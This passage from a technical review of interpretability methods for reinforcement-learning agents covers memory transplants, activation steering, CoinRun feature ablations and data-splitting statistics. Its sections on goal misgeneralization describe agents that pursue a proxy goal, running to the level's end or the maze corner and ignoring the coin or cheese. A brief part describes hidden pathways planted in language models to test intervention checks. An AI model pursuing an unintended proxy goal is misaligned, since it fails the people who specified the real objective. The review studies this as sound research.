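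| Push the memory along a probe's direction | Whether the decoded fact affects the action | Push it equally far in random directions |

Removing almost any units can disrupt an agent, so the effect of removing chosen units needs to be compared with that of removing random ones. iSEE found that ten chosen units mattered more than 50 random ones. The random units should also vary about as much as the chosen ones, since fixing a nearly constant unit at its average changes very little. If removing a unit has no effect, another unit may hold the same information.

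The opposite test keeps a small part of the network and removes the rest. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* reports that a small subset of the agent's parameters is enough to control its goal-directed behaviour. This shows that the agent can do without the other parameters, although the complete agent may still use some of them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, transplanted saved memories into an agent navigating partially observed grid mazes. The agent had a recurrent memory, which it kept between episodes in the same maze. They trained it with evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that bring more reward. In a new maze, the agent typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When it started with a memory saved after the maze had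 become familiar, it took about 50.

The researchers also looked for combinations of memory units that correlated strongly with the agent's routes. When they kept those combinations and randomised the rest of the memory, the agent still took about 50 steps. When they randomised only those combinations, it took about 250 again. The second result could partly reflect general disruption, but the two results together are good evidence that the agent used what those combinations stored. A further test would be to replace the agent's memory with one from a maze where the goal is elsewhere, and see whether the agent heads for that maze's goal location.

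Pushing a memory m along a probe's weights w means replacing it with

m′ = m + α × w ÷ ‖w‖

where α sets the size of the push. If the probe predicts "blue door", a positive α should make the agent act more as if it had seen one. But a probe can use any pattern that accompanies the door, including patterns that the policy ignores. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a language model answer correctly more often, including the probe's own weights. None worked consistently. One learned adjustment raised the reward during training, but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

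Random directions can also be too weak a control. In a memory with 512 units, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.04 (1 ÷ √512) with any particular direction that the policy uses, so most random pushes barely affect the action. A stricter control is the difference between two real memories chosen at random, scaled to the same length.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

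Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, combined probing, a memory limit and transplants. Their agents sensed only egomotion, the change in position and heading after each move, and had no camera or touch sensor. The simulator added up these changes and always gave the agent its position and heading relative to its starting point, along with the goal's coordinates. The agent could learn about walls only from the results of its own movements.

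The agents moved through digital copies of real houses. At each step, they could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. They had up to 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. The agents had a recurrent memory and trained with reinforcement learning for about two billion steps in 483 scenes, earning rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. The researchers tested them on 1,008 episodes in 18 new houses.

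| Agent | Success rate | Path efficiency (SPL) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm with perfect advice | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The Bug algorithm is a reference policy that heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it can get past. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to follow the wall left or right, so the researchers gave it the better direction each time. The blind agent took more efficient routes without this help. The depth-camera agent comes from another study and trained on a larger set of houses, which makes the comparison with it less exact.

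The blind agent also spent most of its time near walls, even though its reward favoured quick routes. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that following walls makes sense for an agent that can't see obstacles and doesn't know the house. To test whether not knowing the house mattered, they trained blind agents in one house each, with fixed coordinates, so the same numbers always meant the same place. These agents learned nearly shortest paths (99% SPL) and didn't follow walls. They succeeded in 100% of episodes in the house they had trained in and 0% in new ones. Training had stored what they needed to know about the house in their weights, as it had with the fixed goal in Dhiman and colleagues' mazes.

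The researchers next used a linear probe to read the memory of the agent trained in many houses. In new houses, the probe identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and it still reached 96% using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers. The researchers compare this with 50% for random guessing, but the share of steps without a collision would be a better baseline. The probe also covers only the latest move, and comparing the last two positions would reveal whether that move caused a collision. The agent's memory contains a clear collision signal, but the researchers didn't remove those ten numbers to see whether the agent stopped following walls.

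### How much of the past the blind agent needs

To find out how far back the useful information went, the researchers limited the agent's memory to its last k observations. At each step, they started from an empty memory, passed those k observations through the network in order and let the agent choose its next action from the result.

With k = 1, the agent almost never succeeded, even though it still received its position, its heading and the location of the goal. It must have lacked other information, such as whether it had just hit a wall. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, when the memory covered an average of 89 metres of travel.

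This test puts the agent in an unusual situation. With k = 100, for example, its memory resembles that of an agent that started 100 steps ago, but an agent that started then might have moved differently. The researchers therefore trained new agents with fixed memory limits. These did better than the original agent did under the same limits, so the first test probably overstates how much history the task requires. Even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, the new agents did worse than an agent with unlimited memory. Some of that shortfall may come from training difficulties, since performance didn't always improve with a longer limit.

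### Decoding a map and transplanting the memory

The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's route, using the agent's final memory. They scored each plan by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. For example, if each region covers 100 squares and they share 50, the score is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. The average score was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network that followed the same routes.

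The decoder could often predict the layout of places the agent had never visited. When the agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder might draw a parallel wall to make a corridor. Some of this knowledge came from the decoder, which had learned what houses usually look like, but the comparison with the untrained network shows that the trained memory contributed too.

To test whether such information could guide behaviour, the researchers copied the memory of one agent, the donor, into a second, the recipient. The donor first travelled from a starting point to a goal. The recipient, also blind and of the same design, then started from the same point with the donor's final memory and had to reach the same goal. It had already learned to use donors' memories in other houses.

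The recipient's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with the donor's 62.9%, but not all of this 22-point gain came from the memory. The researchers left out the episodes in which the donor failed, which alone would raise the donor's score to about 66%. The recipient also began with the donor's final heading, which might have given it a clue. The fairest comparison is with recipients that trained and started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that had followed the donor's route. These two controls did about equally well. The donor's real memory raised path efficiency by 13 points and success by 4 points over both.

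The donor's memory was as useful for travelling from the goal back to the start as from the start to the goal, so the recipient wasn't just repeating the donor's moves. The recipient also took shortcuts. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% of the donors' routes contained at least one unnecessary loop, and the loops averaged 8 metres. Recipients with the real memory cut out much more of this extra distance than the controls did. This may be because the donor's memory kept little information about the loops, since another decoder was worse at recovering the donor's past positions when those positions were part of a loop.

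The evidence that the recipient crossed space the donor had never entered is weaker. In episodes where the donor had been inefficient, the recipient was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the donor's route, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. These distances are one or two forward moves, so most of the gain probably came from skipping loops in the donor's route.

The transplant shows that the memory contained useful information about the house. It is weaker evidence that the donor used this information as a map, because the recipient was trained for billions of steps and learned to read the memory during that training. A more direct test would return the donor to its starting point with its memory intact and no further training, much as Li and colleagues did in their mazes. Another useful control would be to give the recipient a trained donor's memory from a different house,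 which would separate knowledge of this house from anything else a trained memory provides.

The results may not carry over to agents with a first-person view. When Wijmans and colleagues decoded maps from an agent with a depth camera, the untrained network's memory scored slightly higher than the trained agent's on intersection over union (42.9% against 40.1%) but lower on balanced accuracy (53.1% against 61.8%). A sighted agent can look at the walls again, so it may have less need to store them. The transplant wouldn't help settle this, because sighted agents navigate so efficiently that a recipient has little room to improve.

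### Trying to change a transformer agent's goal

Researchers have also tried to change an agent's goal by editing its activations. In one attempt, the agent was a transformer with about five million parameters, trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It received symbols describing its surroundings rather than an image, and its memory was a buffer of past observations. It trained for a billion steps, earning rewards for tasks such as gathering materials and making tools.

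The researchers trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the current observation. If the agent has wood and is standing by a crafting table, its next move is often obvious from the current observation alone. When the researchers shifted the agent's activations along the probes' directions, it didn't pursue different goals.

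These results give no sign that the agent stores a goal that researchers can switch, although they don't rule one out.

Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new task. Combining weights from two tasks usually made the agent pursue both.

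The researchers think these weights strengthen simple reflexes rather than redirect a general ability to plan. The extra training may have created part of the new behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the original agent contained a separate goal for each task. The experiment doesn't test the agent's memory, because the researchers changed how the agent responds to information rather than the information itself.

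### Changing what MemoryDT remembers

Editing a remembered fact worked better in MemoryDT, a small transformer that learned by imitation. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* describes its training on about 24,000 recorded episodes from an agent that had learned by reinforcement learning. MemoryDT is a decision transformer, so it receives a target reward along with past observations and actions, then predicts an action that fits that target. It chooses actions aimed at success when the target is high, and tends to choose actions that fail the task when the target is zero.

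The agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of the grid from above, with itself at the bottom centre. It starts each episode beside a key or a ball, and has to walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object at the end. By then the original object is out of view, but the context holds nine time steps, so it still includes the first observation.

MemoryDT represents each observation as a sum of vectors, one for each object or colour at each position. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) found a direction that separated keys from balls at several positions where the agent might see the object it started beside. They predicted that if the agent had started beside a key, adding vectors for balls at two other positions would make it act as if it had started beside a ball.

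They changed only the first observation and measured the difference between the left and right logits at the end of the corridor. The unedited observation was the negative control, and replacing the key with a ball was the positive control. The score for an edit was

(edited − unedited) ÷ (replaced − unedited)

If the logit difference is 4 for the unedited observation, −4 after replacing the object and −3 after adding the two decoys, the score is −7 ÷ −8, or 0.875. In the experiment, most scores with two decoys were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the highest was 0.92. Single decoys were less reliable. In one case, a single decoy scored 0.43 at one position and 0.03 at the other.

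Bloom and Bailey then changed the observation along the key–ball direction without adding any objects. The logits changed in much the same way, which supports their claim that the decoys worked through this direction. The decoys also worked on a second model with a slightly different design, trained on the same episodes. Adding equally large vectors for irrelevant objects would be an additional control, to measure how much any change of that size affects the turn.

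The edits didn't reverse the turn when the target reward was high and the objects at the end were in one particular arrangement. The earlier post may explain why. It describes an arrangement, apparently the same one, in which MemoryDT should turn left towards the key but instead turns right twice to look back at the original object. It would also turn right to reach the ball, so its first turn is to the right whichever object it remembers. A test of the first turn alone would wrongly suggest that the memory has no effect.

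### When the altered memory is unnatural

The main objection to all these methods is that an altered memory may be one the agent never produces by itself. Its behaviour may then show how it reacts to such a memory rather than how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions produce unnatural activations.

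Suppose all the maze agent's natural memories lie within a circle of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Copying m₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But suppose the policy contains a unit that computes

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1.5)

In natural memories, m₁ + m₂ never exceeds 1.41, so this unit is always 0, but the altered memory raises it to 0.5. If the unit makes a left turn more likely, the agent may turn left as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism that never operates in normal use.

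Researchers can reduce this risk by using complete memories from real episodes. In the two-corridor maze, they can take a memory from an agent that has just reached the junction from corridor A and give it to an agent that has arrived from corridor B. Both agents see the same image, so the transplanted memory fits the scene. Li and colleagues' complete transplant was also natural, because their agent often began an episode remembering the maze, but their partly randomised memories were less natural. Shuffling early frames, as in the POPGym Arcade tests, at least keeps each frame real, while blurring the remembered images of vision-language navigation models does not.

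Changing a memory gradually along a straight line may give it unnatural values along the way. For example, if an agent stores its heading as a point on a circle, with north at (0, 1) and south at (0, −1), the midpoint is (0, 0), which isn't a heading. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curve of natural activations instead. Here it would go from north to south through east or west.

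Another control compares changes of similar size in different places. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested where a language model stores its confidence in an answer. Before the researchers copied in the original activations, the activations at two neighbouring positions were equally similar to the originals (cosine similarity 0.999). Copying at the first position restored 24.3% of the model's confidence, while copying at the next restored none (−1.4%). General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but an unusual pathway that responds only to the first position still could.

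Checking that an altered memory is close to natural ones isn't enough either. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions relied on them. Two common measures of distance from natural activations scored at most 0.62 at identifying the interventions that did, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they scored below chance for every model.

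Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricts activity later in the network. They recorded each later unit's normal range when the model gave a particular answer, then kept the units within those ranges during the intervention. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on abnormal activity. In the circle example, this would hold the extra unit at 0 and remove its push to the left. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

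Searching for the most effective intervention makes the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the successes from one widely used search method depended mainly on the hidden pathways when those pathways visibly affected individual units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual units. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions relied on such activity when the search had to avoid the directions the model normally uses.

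For such searches, Grant and colleagues propose an extra penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty reduced the difference between the two without making the intervention less accurate. They don't present it as a complete solution, because it reduces harmless and harmful differences alike.

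## How randomised layouts change the findings

A result from one maze may not hold in another. The training layouts affect which cues an agent learns to use, and a researcher's ability to tell cues apart depends on the layouts used in analysis.

Suppose agent A trains in a single maze, where the blue door and the red box are both to the left of the junction. Agent B trains in 10,000 mazes where the positions of the door and the box vary independently. When tested in A's maze, both agents turn left every time. More trials in that maze won't reveal why, but trials in two other mazes would.

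| Test maze | Agent with a habit of turning left | Agent that follows the door | Agent that goes to the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door left, box left | Left | Left | Left |
| Door left, box right | Left | Left | Right |
| Door right, box left | Left | Right | Left |

Testing agent A in new layouts can't fully show what it attends to, because it may be unable to find its way in them. The blind agents trained in one house always reached their goal there but never in a new house.

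### Cues that track progress

An agent that trains on a few fixed levels can do well by using anything that shows how far through a level it is. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from Sonic the Hedgehog, a side-scrolling game where the reward depends on moving forward. If an agent makes the same moves each time, it will be at the same pit whenever the timer shows 20 seconds. It can then learn to jump at 20 seconds without learning to recognise pits.

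The researchers trained agents on 47 levels until they earned a reward of 5,000. Saliency maps highlighted the timer, along with clouds and other background objects that move backwards as the character moves forward. Agents that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, could also reach 5,000. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was about 40.

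Agents that saw only the scoreboard learned the training levels, so the scoreboard contained enough information to do so, but the ordinary agents may have combined it with other cues. Blacking out the scoreboard closed only a small part of the gap between training and test rewards. The remaining gap could come from the background or from differences in difficulty between levels.

Song and colleagues describe the general problem by splitting each observation into two parts:

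o = h(f(s), g(s, θ))

Here, s is the underlying state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function g produces features that change from level to level, such as the background, and h combines both sets of features into an image.

Suppose the correct action is s, and the agent receives f = s and g = θ × s. Its policy is a = k₁f + k₂g. In a level where θ = 1, the action is (k₁ + k₂) × s, so any weights that add up to 1 give the correct action. The agent might learn k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1, which ignores f. In a level where θ = −1, that policy outputs −s, the opposite of the correct action. An agent trained on both levels acts correctly in both only if k₁ + k₂ = 1 and k₁ − k₂ = 1, which means k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.

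Two levels are enough in this example because it has only one misleading number. In Song and colleagues' linear experiments, the observation contained 100 useful numbers and, by default, 1,000 level-specific ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the count of level-specific numbers.

The number of levels needed also depends on the network. In another test, the researchers gave networks only the level-specific part of the image, so the networks could succeed only by memorising each level. On a simple control task, one standard network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A second could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of the second couldn't memorise even two. A set of 30 layouts might therefore be enough to prevent memorisation in one agent but not in another.

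When an agent fails in new layouts, its features may lack the information it needs, or later layers may use that information badly. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these cases by retraining part of the network. Their agent has no memory and must pick up a key and unlock a door in a small maze seen from above. The door could be in one of three places, and in the training mazes the colours of the door and key indicated which one. In the test mazes, both were always grey.

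The researchers kept the layers that extract features from the image and used the test mazes to retrain only the layers that choose an action. They then compared this agent with one trained entirely in the test mazes. The table shows lost reward, where 1 is the largest possible loss.

| What the agent could see | Reward lost in test mazes | Regained by retraining the action layers | Regained only with new features |
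|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Everything except colours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except the door's location | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

All three agents had done well in training. The agent that saw everything mostly kept the information it needed, but its action layers responded badly to the unfamiliar colour. The agent that couldn't see the door's location had learned to rely on colour, which was useless in the test mazes. The split between these two causes varied a lot, especially for the agent that saw everything. A probe for the door's location would probably succeed on that agent's features even though the agent fails. A researcher who wants to know why an agent fails in new layouts therefore needs both kinds of test.

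### Training on 100 to 100,000 CoinRun levels

The number of training layouts can also affect how easy it is to understand a network. Researchers studied this with an agent that played CoinRun, a game where a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each level. The agent had an agent-centred view, a single 64 × 64 image that followed the character from the side. It had no memory and one frame can't show motion, so the game displayed the character's speed in a corner of the image. The main agent trained for about two billion steps on randomly generated levels.

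The only reward was for collecting the coin, so the value function estimated the agent's chance of completing the level, with a small discount for delay. The researchers wanted to know which objects raised or lowered this estimate. They took the activations a of the third of five convolutional layers and applied a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇V(αa) dα

The multiplication is unit by unit. The integral averages the gradient as the activations increase from zero to their actual values, so the attributions add up to V(a) − V(0). This avoids a problem with ordinary gradients, which can be close to zero even when a unit matters. In the earlier example of a memory that stores the blue door as tanh(5x), the gradient is only 0.0009 when the door is in view, but integrating it from x = 0 to x = 1 gives 0.9999.

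The layer computes 32 channels at each position, and a single object may affect several of them. The researchers therefore used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. Each row of their table was an image position, and each column was a channel. They first separated positive attributions from negative ones, because the method can't handle negative numbers. To label each pattern, or feature, they looked at the image patches that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

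These features helped explain individual mistakes. The agent failed about one level in 200, often because it had no memory. In one level, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw, and by the time the buzzsaw was visible again, the agent couldn't avoid it. In another, the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved shape in the background resembled a coin, but the agent's behaviour didn't change.

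To test the labels, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction, the edit replaces the activations a at each position with

a′ = a − v × (v · a) ÷ ‖v‖²

For example, if a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then a′ = (0, 4). The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version of the agent failed because of each hazard.

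| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly affected its intended hazard, which is strong evidence that the agent used the features. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also caused some collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. Removing the buzzsaw feature increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

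The researchers then trained new agents on fixed sets of levels, with two training runs for each number of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable (average) | Range of the four ratings |
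|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training success did not reveal these differences. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly throughout each level. The agent seemed to have memorised how much time was left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The Sonic agents used the timer in a similar way.

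The researchers ran this experiment to test the diversity hypothesis they had formed while studying the main agent. The hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns. The researchers found interpretable features for objects, mostly in one middle layer, while the earliest features seemed to be memorised combinations of colours.

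The "only if" half of the hypothesis has a plausible explanation, because an agent that can memorise its levels doesn't need general features. The "if" half is weaker, since an agent may ignore something that varies but doesn't matter to the task. The researchers also tried training on randomly generated artwork, but this didn't improve their method for visualising features. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

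The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other only 9%. The raters could also partly guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose. They stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. The researchers therefore treat the results as illustrative.

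Another problem is that the criteria combine how clear a feature is with how sensible it seems for the agent to use it. If a feature consistently marks a cloud because the agent uses it to track progress, the attribution may be accurate and easy to understand, but a rater who thinks background objects should be irrelevant would give the feature a lower score. The low scores for agents trained on few levels may therefore partly reflect how often those agents used cues that the raters considered wrong.

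The number of training levels is worth checking before interpreting any map. Pandev compared Grad-CAM maps of CoinRun agents trained on just 10 levels, so those maps may largely reflect memorised levels.

### Varied walls but a predictable goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents without recurrent memory on CoinRun levels that varied in many ways but always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The varied obstacles had taught the agents to get past obstacles, but moving right had worked just as well in training as seeking the coin.

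Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. So a feature that responds to coins and raises the value estimate is weak evidence that the policy heads for coins. The earlier CoinRun study used edits to test features for buzzsaws and enemies, but not the coin feature.

An agent that ignores the coin may still collect it often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved to other places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 percentage points more than a reference policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping right, so its success rate is weak evidence that it was looking for the coin.

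Langosco and colleagues also trained the maze agent that Mini and colleagues later studied. Unlike the first-person agent in the running example, this agent sees the whole maze from above in a 64 × 64 image and has no memory. It trained on 100,000 random mazes, each with different walls, but the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They excluded mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner never split, since going to the corner first wouldn't mean ignoring the cheese. They also excluded mazes with the cheese in its usual region. They used the remaining 5,239 for the regression described in the section on behaviour. Removing one of the regression's three distances at a time shows which mattered most.

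| Distances used to predict whether the agent reaches the cheese | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the walking distance from the split to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful predictor of this agent's behaviour, though it would be irrelevant to an agent that took the shortest path to the cheese. Cheese attracted the agent more when it was near where the agent had found it in training.

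Randomising the test mazes doesn't make all these distances independent, because cheese that is close in a straight line also tends to be a short walk away. In an earlier analysis by Mini and colleagues, one of four distances had the opposite effect to what they expected. They later kept only the three distances whose direction of effect stayed the same in 2,000 random splits of the data. Designed layouts can separate factors that are correlated in random mazes. Mini and colleagues showed a pair of mazes in which the two straight-line distances were the same but the walk to the cheese was longer in one, and the agent was much less likely to go for the cheese in that maze.

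In a middle layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese, even when it was far from the training region. The researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The agent therefore often failed to pursue the cheese even though its network represented the cheese's location and could use that information. A convolutional network applies the same features at every position, so one that learns to detect cheese in one corner may also detect it elsewhere without having learned to go there.

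### How much variation is enough

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 2% of the available reward, and training may not correct such a small loss. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of this: a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of mazes where the two goals differ is no larger than the loss that training tolerates.

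In their experiments, agents without memory saw an entire small maze. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that ignored the cheese unless it was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of training mazes was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels made a large difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues widened the cheese's region in their mazes, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed depends on the task and on the misleading cue.

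Another approach is to train more often on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, these tend to be mazes with the cheese away from the corner. With this method, Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed the cheese elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes they drew from.

They also tested agents by keeping the walls and starting position fixed while moving the cheese to 122 different places. Any change in behaviour that isn't due to chance must then come from the cheese's position. But a map made this way describes only one wall layout and, in their case, one training run per setting.

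Agents can sometimes perform well in new layouts without training on varied ones. *Witness* (2026) reports that training on fixed levels of puzzle games also improved performance on unseen boards with the same rules, and concludes that varying the levels was unnecessary. The model could already complete some levels before this training, which may have made it less likely to memorise them. Good scores on new boards are weak evidence of which cues the model used, because a misleading cue may still work on boards made in the same way.

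### Randomised colours and a robot arm

Some researchers randomise the appearance of a scene so that a robot trained in simulation will also work in the real world. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) studied how this changes what information agents use. Each agent moved a simulated robot arm, either Fetch or Jaco, to a red ball. The agents had a recurrent memory and saw the scene through a fixed camera, not from a first-person view. Some also sensed the positions and speeds of the arm's joints.

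The target's location varied for every agent. In half of the training conditions, the researchers also changed the colours and textures of everything except the target at every step. They trained five agents in each condition.

The Jaco results suggest that training with randomised colours made agents rely on their joint sensors instead of on seeing the arm. When the arm was invisible, agents with joint sensors succeeded in 0.1% of tests if they had trained with standard colours and 91.6% if they had trained with randomised colours. General tolerance of unfamiliar images, such as a scene with no visible arm, is unlikely to explain the difference, because Fetch agents trained in the same way succeeded in only 2.3% of tests.

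Dai and colleagues then placed a red cube in the scene as a distraction and made saliency maps by covering small parts of the image. They first tried blurring each part, but some agents seemed to mistake the blurred patch for the target, so they filled each patch from an average of many frames instead. This makes sense for a fixed camera, but in a first-person maze the average frame would mix many different places.

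The maps didn't match the effect of the cube on performance.

| Arm and colours in training | Joint sensors | Saliency on the cube | Success without cube | Success with cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, randomised | No | None visible | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, randomised | Yes | Visible | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Jaco, standard | No | Strong | 99.5% | 27.4% |
| Jaco, standard | Yes | Minimal | 99.5% | 25.8% |

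The cube did more harm to the Fetch arm agents whose saliency map didn't highlight it. It did similar harm to the Jaco arm agents whether their map highlighted it strongly or hardly at all. Dai and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use saliency maps alone. The comparison isn't exact, because each map came from the best agent in its group, while the success rates are averages over all five agents. Some of the mismatch between maps and success rates could be due to differences between training runs.

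The position of the cube may matter too. The best Fetch agent with randomised colours and joint sensors succeeded only 49% of the time when the researchers tested it with the cube in nine different positions. The corresponding group had averaged 96.3% in the main test. Dai and colleagues conclude that position has little effect, because results varied little between the nine positions, but this doesn't explain the much lower average. A test with the distraction in only one place could make an agent look more reliable than it is.

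Randomising colours didn't prepare the agents for every kind of change. Moving the camera by 20 centimetres reduced the success rate of the Fetch agents trained with randomised colours to between 9% and 15%. The Jaco agents trained with randomised colours but without joint sensors even did worse with the simulator's plain colours, succeeding in 65% of tests. Their training apparently hadn't covered those colours.

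### Splitting data by layout

A probe can also memorise layouts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the maze agent's memory contains which half of the maze the red box is in. Within any one layout, the box is always in the same half. If the walls of each maze have a distinctive colour, a probe can identify the maze from that colour and learn which half goes with it. It could score nearly 100% even if the agent had never seen the box.

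| How the researcher splits the data | What the fitting and test data may share |
|---|---|
| By frame | Nearly identical images from neighbouring steps |
| By episode | The same walls, colours and box location |
| By layout | Only the general rules for making mazes |

Splitting the data by episode keeps neighbouring frames apart, but the probe can still score well by recognising mazes it saw in training. If its accuracy falls from 98% to 50% when the researcher splits by layout instead, recognising mazes was all it was doing.

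The test layouts should also be new to the agent if the claim is about how it behaves in unfamiliar places. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025), a study of models that predict how environments will change, uses 336 houses for training and 256 others for evaluation. It is useful to report separate probe scores for layouts the agent trained on and layouts it didn't, in both cases fitting the probe on different layouts from those it is scored on. A much higher score on the agent's training layouts would suggest that having seen them before helps the agent's memory.

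### Counting layouts as well as frames

Frames from the same layout tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 frames contain less information than 10,000 independent observations. Suppose a researcher collects m frames from each of k layouts, and any two frames from the same layout have a correlation of ρ in the quantity being measured, such as whether the probe is right. The number of independent frames that would give an equally precise average is

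effective number = k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 50 layouts, 200 frames from each and a correlation of 0.1 between frames from the same layout, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 20.9, or about 480. If the probe is right 80% of the time, treating all 10,000 frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8 percentage points. The correct interval is about ±3.6 points.

The table shows how the effective number changes with other ways of collecting data, using the same correlation.

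| Layouts | Frames per layout | Total frames | Effective number | Interval for 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 480 | ±3.6 points |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 490 | ±3.5 points |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 960 | ±2.5 points |
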